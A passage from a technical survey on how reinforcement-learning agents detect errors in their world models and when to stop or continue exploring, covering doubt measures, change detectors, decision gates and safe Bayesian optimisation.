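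All these delays are measured in observations of the action in question. If the robot takes the lane once every 20 working days, 22 observations take 440 working days. As Gerogiannis and colleagues point out, a good learning algorithm soon concentrates on the actions that look best, so it can miss changes in the others.

### Confident predictions without data behind them

The sharpness of a prediction, often measured by its entropy, describes how spread out the predicted outcomes are, not how much data supports them. Suppose the robot has gone down the lane 100 times and has towed a trailer along the canal 100 times, but has never towed the trailer down the lane. Its model might still predict with 99% probability that towing the trailer down the lane will take 12 minutes. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, a model has excellent support for its prediction, even though it gives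 heads and tails about equal probability.

Agreement among several models has a similar weakness. Networks trained on the robot's record all lack data on the same combination, so they may extrapolate in the same way and all predict 12 minutes.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, published in September, measure the support directly. Their system, LucidWM, assigns every predicted transition a doubt between 0 and 1:

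doubt = W / (W + S)

The doubt in a prediction is W/(S + W), where S is the amount of evidence behind the prediction and W is a constant, usually 2. In a table of counts, S is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. Eight trials give a doubt of 2/10 = 0.2. An untried combination has a doubt of 1, even if the agent has often visited that state and often taken that action elsewhere. Wen and colleagues give an example in which eight trials led to three possible outcomes six, two and zero times. The prediction is 67%, 27% and 7%. If the same prediction were based on 198 units of evidence, its expected squared error would be 18 times smaller, but its entropy would be the same.

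DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every prediction so that it never rules out any outcome. Wen and colleagues prove that this amounts to assuming 198 units of evidence for every transition, including those the agent has never experienced.

A neural network has no table of counts, so LucidWM reads S from the same outputs that produce the prediction. Ordinary training does not determine S, because many values of S give the same prediction and fit the data equally well. Wen and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero, so that it stays high only where recorded transitions support it. They prove that, for a table, this gives a doubt close to the count-based one (0.24 instead of 0.2 in their example). In a network, all transitions share the same parameters, so whether the doubt reflects experience has to be tested by experiment.

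LucidWM multiplies the trust in each step of a multi-step plan, so one unsupported step lowers the weight of everything the agent imagines after it. The trust in a step is roughly one minus its doubt. If an imagined sequence has two steps of doubt 0.4 and no other doubtful steps, the product drops to 0.61 after the first and 0.37 after the second, and stays there.

### Alarms from doubt

Wen and colleagues trained agents in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened its door. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a view of the new room as less familiar than a view of the old maze, so random guessing would score 0.5. Doubt scored between 0.77 and 0.96 on four different world models. On DreamerV3, where doubt scored 0.77, entropy scored 0.31 and disagreement among three separately trained models scored 0.21. Both usually ranked the new room as more familiar than the old maze,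 because its walls were familiar. One-step prediction error, which is close to what Domberg and Schildbach monitor, scored 0.10. The gap was narrower on a world model called OC-STORM, where entropy scored 0.75 and doubt 0.82.

In another experiment, LucidWM controlled a simulated running cheetah. Its doubt crossed the alarm line before each of 20 consecutive falls, by a median of four steps, while the entropy of the same predictions did not warn of any of them. This is a clear advantage over monitoring prediction error, which can be measured only after the outcome. But a count of falls does not show how often the alarm sounds when no fall follows.

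LucidWM can also trigger a veto when its doubt stays above the alarm line for three frames. The agent turns away, and then its policy resumes. On two altered maps, 143 of 145 vetoes occurred inside a room that had changed. On the map with the opened door, all 127 vetoes were in the new room. On the other map, 16 of 18 were in a dead end that Wen and colleagues had repainted.

The most striking result comes from a single pair of runs with the same network and random seed, in which an agent reached its goal in 190 steps with the veto and 362 without it. The veto fired at step 24 and turned the agent out of the dead end, where the other agent circled until step 262. The case is odd because the repainting moved no walls and the map the agent had learned was still correct. If a repainted room had been on the shortest route, the veto might have slowed the agent down.

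A larger experiment found a smaller benefit. In Crafter, a survival game, an agent chose among eight imagined futures at each step. Over 50 seeds, it died 3.80 times per 1,000 steps when it weighted the futures by trust and 4.08 times when it did not. Low trust identifies bad predictions only moderately well. Over ten runs, Wen and colleagues dropped the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust, comparing only steps equally far into the future. This removed 11% of the prediction error, while the same procedure using entropy removed 3.6%.

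Doubt is a poor signal of drift in familiar places. After 100 trips down the lane, a table of counts gives the robot a doubt of about 0.02. If the council then licenses more stalls, each crowded trip adds to the count and lowers the doubt further, even though the prediction is getting worse. LucidWM has the same property by design, and Wen and colleagues prove that a new observation never raises its doubt about the current state. A changed world often leads the agent into unfamiliar scenes, where its doubt rises. If the scenes stay familiar, the agent can detect the change only by comparing its predictions with results. It needs both signals, because it has no results to compare for an action it has never tried.

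### Tests that almost never fire

Some detectors use only reward, not the model's predictions of states. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents the best known, MASTER, which is designed for worlds that change at unknown times. MASTER uses a learning algorithm with a guaranteed upper limit on the reward it will lose in a stable world. If the algorithm loses more than that, the world has probably changed.

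MASTER runs copies of a learning algorithm for randomly scheduled periods of different lengths, and always follows the currently scheduled copy with the shortest period. Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. If a finished copy's average reward is much higher than the lowest recent estimate, something has improved. If the average estimate is much higher than the average reward, something has got worse. In either case, MASTER starts learning again. Wei and Luo presented a proof that its regret is of the best possible order, and that it achieves this without being given the rate at which the world changes.

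Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out how large "much higher" has to be. Over a horizon of T steps, the threshold of the first test is at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √T

where δ is the allowed probability of error. All rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so no difference between them can exceed 1. At a million steps the threshold is at least 15.6. It falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion steps, which Gerogiannis and colleagues prove is the shortest horizon at which both tests could possibly fire. The second test has a threshold a third as high, and the same arithmetic puts its minimum at about 80 million steps. These figures assume the most favourable rewards and a δ close to 1. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for a two-armed bandit, the simplest problem of all, the minimum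 is 143 billion. At ten decisions a second, an agent would need about four years to make 1.24 billion decisions and about 450 years to make 143 billion.

The regret guarantee has the same defect. Up to a horizon of 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, the bound is larger than the most reward the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing. In simulations on bandit problems, MASTER behaved much like an algorithm that restarts at random, and algorithms with ordinary change detectors did better.

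In their 2026 work on DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee. At one step, Wei and Luo condition on an event that changes the probabilities in MASTER's random schedule, but they keep using the old probabilities. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to repair the proof, which leaves the guarantee unproven. They also calculate that, in a general problem with a finite table of states, MASTER would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could fire.

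The replacements test the world directly, an approach that *DAL* (2025) calls "detect-the-model". DAL handles bandits, and DARLING handles problems with many states. DARLING sets aside some episodes as probes, in which the agent acts at random. For each combination of state, action and step, it records the reward and, for each possible next state, a 1 if the agent landed there and a 0 if it did not. It then runs the generalised likelihood-ratio test on each record, and an alarm in any of them restarts the learning algorithm, which never receives the probe data. Over 50,000 episodes in ten test environments, DARLING earned more reward than every rival, including MASTER.

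Probes can detect a change only if they reach the place where it happened. Suppose a probing agent visits a state in 5% of probes and chooses among four actions, and one episode in 50 is a probe. A given action in that state then yields one observation every 4,000 episodes on average, so 22 observations take about 88,000 episodes. DARLING's guarantee assumes that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart. DARLING still did well in experiments where these assumptions almost always failed, but it depends on probes to detect changes. DAL needs fewer probes because it uses the structure of the problem. For example, if reward is a linear function of d features, it has to probe at most d actions.

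Detectors like these therefore need the agent to keep exploring. If it stops, they get no new evidence about hidden errors.

### Finding the cause

After a bad result, the agent has to decide what to repair. Its model may have misled it, or its decision rule may have made poor use of a good model. Zhu and colleagues make this precise by splitting the loss R into two parts:

R = A + W

A is the best possible return minus the return the agent's planner would achieve with a perfect model, so it measures the loss caused by the planner. W is the planner's return with a perfect model minus its actual return, so it measures the effect of the model's errors. W can be negative, because a wrong model sometimes leads a poor planner to a good action.

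The proof uses the agent with three actions whose planner compares only the first two. The reward is worth 10 points. The agent takes the first action and earns nothing, so R is 10. If the second action would have led to the reward 70% of the time, the planner would have earned 7 points on average with a perfect model, so W is 7 and A is 3. If the second action works only 20% of the time, W is 2 and A is 8. The agent's record is the same in both cases because it took only the first action.

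The theorem is that no method can separate A from W using this record, even with unlimited episodes and full knowledge of the planner and the model. The record has the same distribution in the two extreme worlds, where A is 0 and where A is 10, so any estimate x computed from it does too. The distances from x to 0 and to 10 add up to at least 10, so the average error over the two worlds is at least 5. An estimator that always answers 5 therefore does as well as any other in the worst case. The result still holds if the planner estimates values from a limited number of simulated episodes.

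This is a worst case, built so that the model never makes a visible error. An agent with a contradiction signal knows that its model is wrong somewhere, but not that the error caused the loss, because the error may not affect the decision. The theorem also covers only passive records, so it does not rule out settling the question with targeted trials, as Zhu and colleagues did in their experiment. Their own method uses a gate that checks one proposed decision at a time, without trying to determine what caused a loss.

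Faulty sensors are a third possible cause. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose cameras and other instruments fail while they are working. It measures surprise as the divergence between the world model's estimates of the current state before and after a new observation. In its tests, surprise grew with the amount of noise added to the sensors.

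One method treats high surprise as evidence against the observation. If the agent has several sensors, it looks for the subset that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the others. If it has only one, it rejects badly corrupted readings and acts on the state its model predicts. Tests with several sensors used the CARLA driving simulator and Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The faults included glare, blocked views and delayed signals. With up to five sensors failing at once, agents that dropped the surprising sensors generally kept more of their reward than agents without this ability.

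Every fault in these experiments was a sensor fault, and at least one sensor always worked, so trusting the model was the right response by design. The same rule could do harm when the world has changed. If the council licenses more stalls, the robot's camera will show crowds that are unlikely under its model. A robot that ignores sensors with surprising readings would discard accurate evidence against its model and keep using it, which is another way lock-in can happen.

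Comparing several instruments can help an agent distinguish a change in the world from a faulty sensor. A crowded lane should affect both the camera picture and the trip time, whereas a smeared lens affects only the picture. Prediction errors can also reveal faults in the connection between the agent and the world. When Domberg and Schildbach moved their quadcopter controller from simulation to reality, the errors quickly exposed flipped coordinate axes and mismatched control signals. Comparing instruments fails if one cause, such as fog or a weak battery, disturbs them all together. An agent with a single sensor has nothing to compare it with, so it cannot tell from high surprise alone whether the lane is crowded or the lens is dirty.

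## Rules for when to stop exploring

An agent that has found evidence against its model can use a simple rule to decide whether to keep exploring. It compares what the agent would gain from a trial if the model is right with what the agent would lose if the model is wrong.

### A break-even rule

Suppose an agent has 20 steps left and a known action that earns 0.5 points a step. According to its model, an untried action has a 30% chance of earning 0.9 points a step and a 70% chance of earning 0.1, and a single trial would show which. The trial earns 0.34 points on average, 0.16 less than the known action. If the untried action is better, the agent earns 0.4 more points on each of the remaining 19 steps. The expected gain on those steps is 0.3 × 19 × 0.4 = 2.28 points, so the trial has an expected net gain of 2.28 − 0.16 = 2.12 points.

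This figure assumes that the model is right. Let w be the probability that it is wrong, and L the number of points that the trial then loses compared with the known action. The trial has an expected value of (1 − w) × 2.12 − w × L, so the agent should stop exploring when

w > 2.12 / (2.12 + L)

With L = 10 the limit is 0.17, and with L = 0.5 it is 0.81. A trial that pays nothing and wastes one step loses 0.5 points. A trial that destroys the agent loses the 10 points that the known action would have paid over 20 steps. The same calculation for other horizons gives these limits:

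| Steps left | Value of the trial if the model is right | Limit on w if a failure wastes one step | Limit on w if a failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 2.12 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 11.72 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 119.72 | 0.996 | 0.19 |

With a long horizon, a harmless trial is worth making even if the model is very probably wrong. When a failure is permanent, a longer horizon increases the possible loss as well as the possible gain, and the highest probability of model error at which a trial is still worth making never rises above 0.194.

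The agent can calculate w from its contradiction signals if it starts with a prior. Suppose its designers give a new model a 2% chance of being wrong, or odds of 1 to 49. Evidence that is ten times more probable if the model is wrong multiplies those odds by ten, which raises w to 0.17. The agent should stop when the odds, w/(1 − w), exceed 2.12/L. With 20 steps left, it should stop at a likelihood ratio of about 10 if a failure is permanent and about 208 if a failure wastes one step. The threshold of 1,000 in the earlier example of a likelihood-ratio test would suit a loss of only about 0.1 points.

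L is hard to set because it cannot be calculated from a model that leaves out the danger. The designers have to estimate it from what they know about the robot and the streets.

The rule also leaves out what the agent learns from a failure. If the trial exposes the error, and a corrected model would earn G more points afterwards, the net loss is L − G. When G is larger than L, the agent should make the trial however doubtful the model is. Much of the disagreement about whether surprise should stop or start exploration is about the sizes of L and G.

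### Returning to the best policy on record

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) presents Safe-FALCON, an algorithm for contextual bandit problems that stops learning when its rewards fall too low. In each round of these problems, the agent sees some information (the context), chooses an action and receives a reward. Its choice doesn't affect later contexts, so the agent can lose reward but cannot trap itself.

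Safe-FALCON modifies an earlier algorithm, FALCON+, which works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, FALCON+ fits a model to the data from the previous epoch. In each round it then takes every action other than the best-looking one with probability

1 / (K + γ × gap)

where K is the number of actions and the gap is how much worse the action looks than the best one. The parameter γ grows from epoch to epoch, so the agent explores less and less. With two actions and a gap of 0.5, the worse-looking action has a probability of 14% when γ is 10 and 2% when γ is 100.

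FALCON+ has the best possible rate of regret if one of the models it can fit is true. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. The context is a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always gives 0.5. The best policy takes action 1 only when x is above 0.5, for an average reward of 0.75. The agent fits straight lines to the rewards, so its model is misspecified.

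A straight line can still lead to the right decisions. If the agent's data on action 1 cover all values of x evenly, the best-fitting line is −0.25 + 1.5x. This line reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the agent chooses correctly in every context. But it then rarely takes action 1 when x is low, so nearly all its new data on action 1 come from contexts where the action pays 1, and the next line is almost flat. In the extreme case, the agent takes action 1 everywhere and its average reward drops to 0.5. Doing so gives it data on all values of x again, the next line leads to correct choices, and the cycle repeats. Over 50 simulations, the average regret per epoch fell at first and later began to rise.

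Safe-FALCON adds a test and a fallback:

1. After each epoch, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the reward of that epoch's policy. This is the average reward minus √( ln(m²/δ′) / 2n ), where m is the number of the epoch, n is its length and δ′ sets the chance of error.
2. It keeps the highest of these bounds, l. The best policy must earn at least l, barring an unlucky error.
3. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of each epoch, and at its end, it compares the total reward so far with a limit L_t. The limit is t × l after t rounds, minus the length of the first epoch, an allowance for noise, and an allowance for the regret that FALCON+ could have built up with a correct model.
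4. If the total is below L_t, it switches for good to the policy with the highest lower bound.

If the total reward falls below the limit, the shortfall is larger than bad luck and the normal loss of reward during learning can explain. The test uses only rewards, so a model error that does not lower them does not set it off.

Choosing by lower bound protects the agent from a policy that did well only by chance. With δ′ = 0.01, a policy that averaged 0.70 over the 512 rounds of epoch 10 has a lower bound of 0.61. One that averaged 0.69 over the 1,024 rounds of epoch 11 has a lower bound of 0.62, so Safe-FALCON chooses it. The policy it freezes is randomised, so the agent still sometimes takes the action that looks worse, but it no longer learns from the results.

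Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran Safe-FALCON on the same example with a second test that checks the current epoch's average reward. The agents switched to their fallbacks some time after epoch 12, and their regret then stayed level instead of rising. The theory allows for a long wait, though. With two actions and δ′ = 0.01, the learning allowance in the second test stays above 0.25 points a round until the previous epoch contains about 140,000 rounds. In this example, 0.25 is the whole difference between a perfect epoch and the worst one described above.

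The main theorem shows that misspecification adds at most a constant times √(KB) × T to regret over T rounds. B is the best available model's mean squared error under whichever of the agent's possible policies makes that error largest. If K is 2 and the model is typically off by 0.1, √(KB) is about 0.14, so the limit on extra regret is on the order of 0.14 points per round.

A matching lower bound supports the decision to stop. For any number of actions and any B up to 1/(2K), Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a problem in which every policy derived from the agent's models loses at least a constant times √(KB) per round. On such a problem, further exploration with the same models cannot reduce the loss below that level. This is a worst case, though. In the example with the step at 0.5, a straight line can produce the optimal policy, so an agent that stops exploring with a worse policy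 gives up reward.

An agent can also get this guarantee without halting. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, run several copies of a bandit algorithm, each of which assumes a different level of misspecification, and a master algorithm learns which copy to favour. The levels are guesses because it does not seem possible to estimate the true level without knowing the true average rewards. The method's regret grows at the same rate as Safe-FALCON's, and the agent keeps learning throughout, but Safe-FALCON is simpler and needs only one copy.

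Once Safe-FALCON switches to its fallback policy, it never explores again. It also stops testing, so it cannot detect whether the fallback has become a bad policy. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that contexts and rewards come from a fixed distribution. If that distribution drifts, a policy that had the best record last year could lose reward indefinitely. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave the design of an algorithm that keeps experimenting after the switch to future work.

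### Checking one decision at a time

A complete halt treats all of the model's suggestions alike, including those about actions that the model predicts well. The gate that Zhu and colleagues propose in *Dual-Frontier* checks each suggestion separately. It compares a candidate plan with a reference policy, using three numbers. S is the advantage that the model predicts for the candidate. B is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and ξ is a bound on the error from estimating it with a limited number of simulated runs. The agent adopts the candidate only if

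S − B − ξ > 0

Otherwise the agent keeps to the reference policy. If S is larger than ξ but does not clear both bounds, the candidate is promising but unproven, so the agent collects real data to check it.

This gate is much stricter than the break-even rule because it allows for the largest distortion that the model's error could cause, while the break-even rule weighs the possible loss by the chance that the model is wrong. The trial in the first example has S = 2.12. If the reference action's value is certain and the one-step error is ε_p, the bound on value error for a 20-step plan gives B = 190 ε_p, so the trial passes only if ε_p is below about 0.011.

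Where nobody can calculate B from first principles, Zhu and colleagues estimate it from past decisions with known results. In the simplest version, the agent records how far the predicted advantage was from the true one in each of 99 comparable decisions. If it sets B to the 90th smallest error, a new error will exceed B with probability at most 10%. The chance of adopting a candidate that is no improvement is then at most 10% plus the chance that ξ is too small.

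That guarantee covers all candidates, including those the gate rejects. If the total chance of error is 10% and the gate accepts 20% of candidates, up to half of the accepted ones could be bad. The guarantee also requires new decisions to resemble the old ones, and drift can make them differ.

Zhu and colleagues first tested the gate in small simulated worlds, where they could calculate the true result of every decision. Over 11,520 requests, an agent that accepted every predicted improvement made a harmful choice in 5.10% of cases, and the gate reduced this to 0.30%. In another experiment, agents updated their policies while collecting a fixed amount of real data. An agent without a gate made 44 harmful updates. An agent with a gate made 10 when it spread its data collection evenly, and 4 when it collected data about decisions still in doubt.

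They then returned to the tool-using language-model agents for which accepting every revision had sometimes been disastrous. In this experiment, each rule for accepting revisions worked with the same proposals from the same world model. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed, averaged over three benchmarks:

| Rule for accepting the world model's revision | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
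|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Always | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| If the model's confidence is high | 68.7 | 72.5 |
| If repeated outputs agree | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| If the predicted risk is low | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Dual-Frontier gate | 91.6 | 92.0 |

With the gate, the Llama agent accepted about 58% of the revisions and scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model that averaged 84.6% on the same benchmarks. Both thresholds in the gate raised the Llama agent's score, from 84.6% when it accepted every revision with a positive S, to 87.3% when S had to exceed ξ, and to 91.6% when S also had to exceed B.

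These are large gains, but the conditions were favourable. Zhu and colleagues calibrated the gate on 20% of the requests in each benchmark, using the correct answers, so the test requests resembled the ones used for calibration. The agent and the world model also tended to fail on different requests, and a gate will help less when they make the same mistakes. On the API-Bank benchmark, the Llama agent's own answers and the world model's revisions each failed about a third of the time. If these failures had been independent, even a perfect choice between the two answers would have succeeded only about 88% of the time, yet the gate reached 98.6%.

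A gate also needs evidence before it opens. Suppose an action gives a reward with probability 0.5 + γ in one possible world and 0.5 − γ in another. Zhu and colleagues prove that a test that identifies the right world 95% of the time in both cases needs at least 26 real observations when γ is 0.08 and 414 when it is 0.02. An agent can reduce the number of observations per decision by using the same data for many decisions. In one experiment, a single check of 664 observations was enough for 200 later decisions, whereas a new test for every decision would have taken 350,400 observations. With little data, the gate may reject everything, as Zhu and colleagues found in some of their simulated worlds. If the agent then collects no more data, it has in effect stopped for good.

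### Gates that depend on the model in doubt

If the error bound B comes from the doubtful model, it can fail along with that model. The clearest evidence comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which engineers use to tune a machine, such as a robot's controller, when some settings would damage it. They begin with a few settings they know are safe. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a model that gives every setting an estimated performance μ and an uncertainty σ. It tries a new setting only if μ − βσ is above a safety limit, for some multiplier β.

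The best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt, has a proof that it will probably never try an unsafe setting. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out that the proof requires a particular value of the parameter β. That value depends on the norm of the unknown performance function, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. They know of no implementation that used the correct β. Programmers had used constants such as 2, 3 or 4 instead.

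To see whether this matters, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on artificial functions with a norm of 10. With β fixed at 2, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With β calculated from the correct formula and the true norm, it never did. When they used the correct formula with a norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs were unsafe. The guarantee would have allowed about 100. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) reports a similar failure when SafeOpt's assumption about the smoothness of the function is wrong.

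Assuming a very large norm widens the uncertainty until no new setting passes the gate, and the algorithm gets stuck. Engineers also don't know what counts as large, because there is no established way to work out the norm from what they know about a machine. *PACSBO* (2024) describes an algorithm that estimates the norm from data instead. Fiedler and colleagues object to a similar proposal for another constant because the trials used to estimate it would already have to be safe.

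*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) proposes a method called LoSBO. It uses a Gaussian process to suggest which settings are worth trying, but determines which are safe from a limit on how fast performance can change between settings and a limit on the measurement noise. Suppose a controller's measured score is 8 at its present setting, the safe minimum is 5, the noise is at most 0.5, and the score can change by at most 2 for each unit of the setting. The engineers can then move the setting by up to (8 − 0.5 − 5)/2 = 1.25 units. The two limits can be wrong too, but engineers can often derive them from physics or a detailed simulation, and an error in the Gaussian process does not affect safety. The paper recommends LoSBO for tuning controllers on this basis.

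Observed prediction errors are another source of evidence from outside the model. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use them to decide when a robot should switch from its task policy to a safety policy. Such robots usually switch when the estimated safety of the next state is too low, but they learn to estimate safety by practising inside the world model. Their filter compares each predicted state with the state the robot infers from its camera. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then acts on the lowest safety value within that radius. If the designers want errors to exceed the radius on 10% of steps, one miss enlarges the radius as much as nine accurate predictions shrink it.

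Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated car with a slippery patch of ground where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. Cars with earlier safety filters hit an obstacle. One of those filters relied on disagreement among several predictors, which stayed low even on the patch. Their filter registered larger errors as soon as the car entered the patch, and it steered the car away in time.

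The filter still depends on the world model, because the robot learned both its safety values and its safety policy inside that model. If the model is badly wrong, the fallback may be wrong too, whereas Safe-FALCON returns to a policy whose past performance has been measured. Cao and Bansal's statistical guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and a newly slippery patch breaks that assumption.

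### Surprise as a reason to explore

Many algorithms respond to signs that their world model may be wrong by exploring more instead of stopping. Explicit Explore-Exploit, or E³, divides states into known and unknown ones. The agent plans either to reach an unknown state or to collect as much reward as it can among the known ones. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) extends this to problems with too many states to list. The agent keeps a set of candidate models and looks for the policy on which their predictions disagree most. If the disagreement is above a tolerance, the agent follows that policy and discards any model that fits the results badly. Once no policy produces enough disagreement, it picks any remaining model and follows the policy that collects the most reward under that model.

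This works because two models that make different predictions cannot both be right, so every round of exploration yields evidence against at least one of them. Henaff proves that the agent finds a near-optimal policy if the initial set contains the true model. Without that assumption, exploration can eliminate every model. With enough data and a tight tolerance, Henaff's rule would discard both of the pricing firm's demand models. His algorithm doesn't specify what to do then, but an empty set is a useful signal that the data contradict every model, and Thompson sampling never gave the firm such a signal.

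Henaff's practical version keeps between four and eight neural networks instead of every possible model. He acknowledges that it could fail if all the networks make the same wrong predictions about an unexplored region with high rewards. But he found that different starting weights and training samples made the networks diverse enough in his experiments.

Other agents receive a bonus for surprise, much like the one Sutton gave his maze agent. In Plan2Explore (Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak, 2020), the only reward is disagreement among several predictors, and the agent plans inside its world model to find the actions that would produce the most disagreement. It explored simulated bodies for a million steps without any task, and learned to jump, run and flip. When the researchers then gave it tasks, it solved most of them, about as well as an agent that had received task rewards throughout. Learning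 to flip might damage a physical robot.

The earliest curiosity bonuses rewarded prediction error. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) explains why this fails in noisy places. An agent that watches a coin being tossed makes the same errors however long it watches, so the bonus never fades. A later version rewards the reduction in error after learning, which is zero for a coin. But a misspecified model may also fail to reduce errors that follow a pattern. For the robot whose stalls come only on Wednesdays, the bonus would fade as if the crowds were random.

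Surprise can also decide when an agent explores. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When should agents explore?*, study agents that switch between an exploring mode and an exploiting mode within one game. One of their triggers measures how far recent results differ from the agent's own earlier estimate:

| V(s_{t−k}) − (rewards over the last k steps) − γᵏ V(s_t) |

If an agent valued its position at 20 points, has since collected 3, and now values its position at 10, the discrepancy is 7 points (ignoring the discount). The agent begins to explore when the discrepancy is high. Since the size of the discrepancy differs between games, the threshold adapts to recent discrepancies so that the agent switches to exploring at a chosen average rate, such as once every 100 steps.

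On seven Atari games, exploring for stretches within a game gave better results overall than deciding whether to explore step by step or game by game. In *Frostbite*, an agent using the surprise trigger clearly beat an equivalent agent that ignored surprise, but in the other games its advantage depended on the game and the settings. An adaptive threshold is unsuitable as a general alarm because, if every prediction gets worse at once, the threshold rises with the errors and the agent keeps switching at its usual rate.

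*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) combines the two responses in an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the world model as a computer program, which must reproduce the result of every recorded move. If a prediction fails, the agent abandons its plan, uses a few moves to collect related counterexamples, and then rewrites the program. It also tallies how each type of object has responded to each action, and tries combinations with few or inconsistent results.

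The system completed 20 of the 25 public games. It scored 78.4%, up from 1.5% for the language model alone, on a measure that compares the number of moves with a human player's. Without the counts that guide its exploration, it scored 20 points lower. These games suit the method well. In a deterministic game, one failed prediction proves that the model has an error, and a bad move usually wastes only moves. The agent can also rewrite any part of its model, including the list of things that exist in the game.

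### Treating the unknown as forbidden

The most cautious rules come from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything before deployment. The algorithm in *MOReL* (2020) classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, according to how accurate the model is there. In practice, a pair counts as unknown if the predictions of several models differ by more than a threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Any plan that reaches an unknown pair goes to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward. Another algorithm, MOPO, instead subtracts a penalty that depends on the uncertainty, according to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A plan can therefore still pass through an uncertain region if the reward is high enough.

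*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the imagined run at an unknown combination, with no further reward and no penalty. This discourages the agent from entering unknown combinations only when continuing the run would earn more reward. If a robot lost a point for every minute of a delivery, ending the run early would score higher than completing the trip, so the robot would learn to seek out unknown combinations. MOReL prevents this with a large penalty.

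MOReL thus penalizes disagreement among several learned models, while Plan2Explore rewards it. The break-even rule explains the difference. An offline agent cannot collect data to correct its model while it plans, so G is zero and an unknown action brings only risk. Plan2Explore's agent explores in a simulator, where L is close to zero and all new data improve the model.

Even when an agent can collect data, as Plan2Explore can, G depends on whether the agent can revise the part of its model that is wrong. Disagreement among models usually means that data are scarce, which exploration can fix. Contradictions that continue after thousands of observations suggest that the model has the wrong form. If the agent can only adjust the parameters, as in the straight-line example, more exploration will not remove the error, and returning to a policy with a good record is better. An agent that can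 rewrite its model, like OPINE-World, has much more to gain from looking for counterexamples, as long as each one is easy to obtain.

An agent also needs a good fallback before it stops exploring. The robot can fall back on the canal path, but an agent at the start of an unfamiliar game has no policy with a track record. If it stops exploring, it can only repeat moves it has no reason to think are good.

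## What happens when an agent only exploits until its model is repaired

An agent with a good fallback can build the halt into a single rule, the exploit-until-repaired policy:

1. The agent compares each outcome with its model's prediction and records both.
2. When the contradiction signals, or the lack of supporting data, pass the threshold, it stops exploring and takes only the actions of its fallback policy.
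3. Meanwhile, it revises the model using everything in the record.
4. It may explore again once a revised model agrees with the recorded contradictions as well as with the earlier data.

Safe-FALCON stops after step 2, because it never revises its model once it has switched.

Step 3 can work only if the record contains the data the repair needs. Suppose the market stalls come only on Wednesdays and the robot has a log of 100 trips down the lane. Adding the day of the week to the model repairs it, and the robot doesn't need another trip. But if the robot has made only seven trips, and stalls crowded the lane on the last five, the stalls might be there for a festival week or for good. The robot can't tell which from those seven trips or from a year of trips along the canal.

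The cost of the policy depends on where the error lies:

- If the error affects the actions that the agent takes while exploiting, exploitation exposes it.
- If it is a hidden error, exploitation never exposes it.
- If the fallback itself is bad, the agent loses reward for as long as the repair takes.

### An error on the path in use

Exploitation exposes some model errors, such as the one in Sutton's blocking maze, where the short path closed after 1,000 steps. The agents made ten simulated moves for every real one, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

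Dyna-Q's model is a table of the last observed result of each move. When the agent walks into the new barrier, it immediately corrects the entry for that move. Planning then lowers the values of the squares that led there, until other moves look at least as good and the agent tries them. So the agent found the error in one step and spent the rest of its roughly 800 recovery steps looking for the new path.

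The third agent, Dyna-AHC, did much worse. It has no separate value for each action and only gradually strengthens or weakens its tendency to take one. Sutton reports that it earned almost no reward after the path closed, although it constantly encountered evidence of the closure. An agent can therefore get plenty of evidence that its model is wrong and still fail to recover if it has no good way to turn a corrected model into new behaviour.

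### An error the agent never meets

In the shortcut maze, a shorter route opened after 3,000 steps, but ordinary Dyna-Q kept using the longer one. Nothing it observed contradicted its model, so the exploit-until-repaired policy would not have reached its second step.

Occasional random moves don't help much. If an agent moves at random 10% of the time and has four moves to choose from, it picks any particular unfavoured move 2.5% of the time. If the shortcut requires five such moves in a row, the chance of making them on a given attempt is about one in 100 million.

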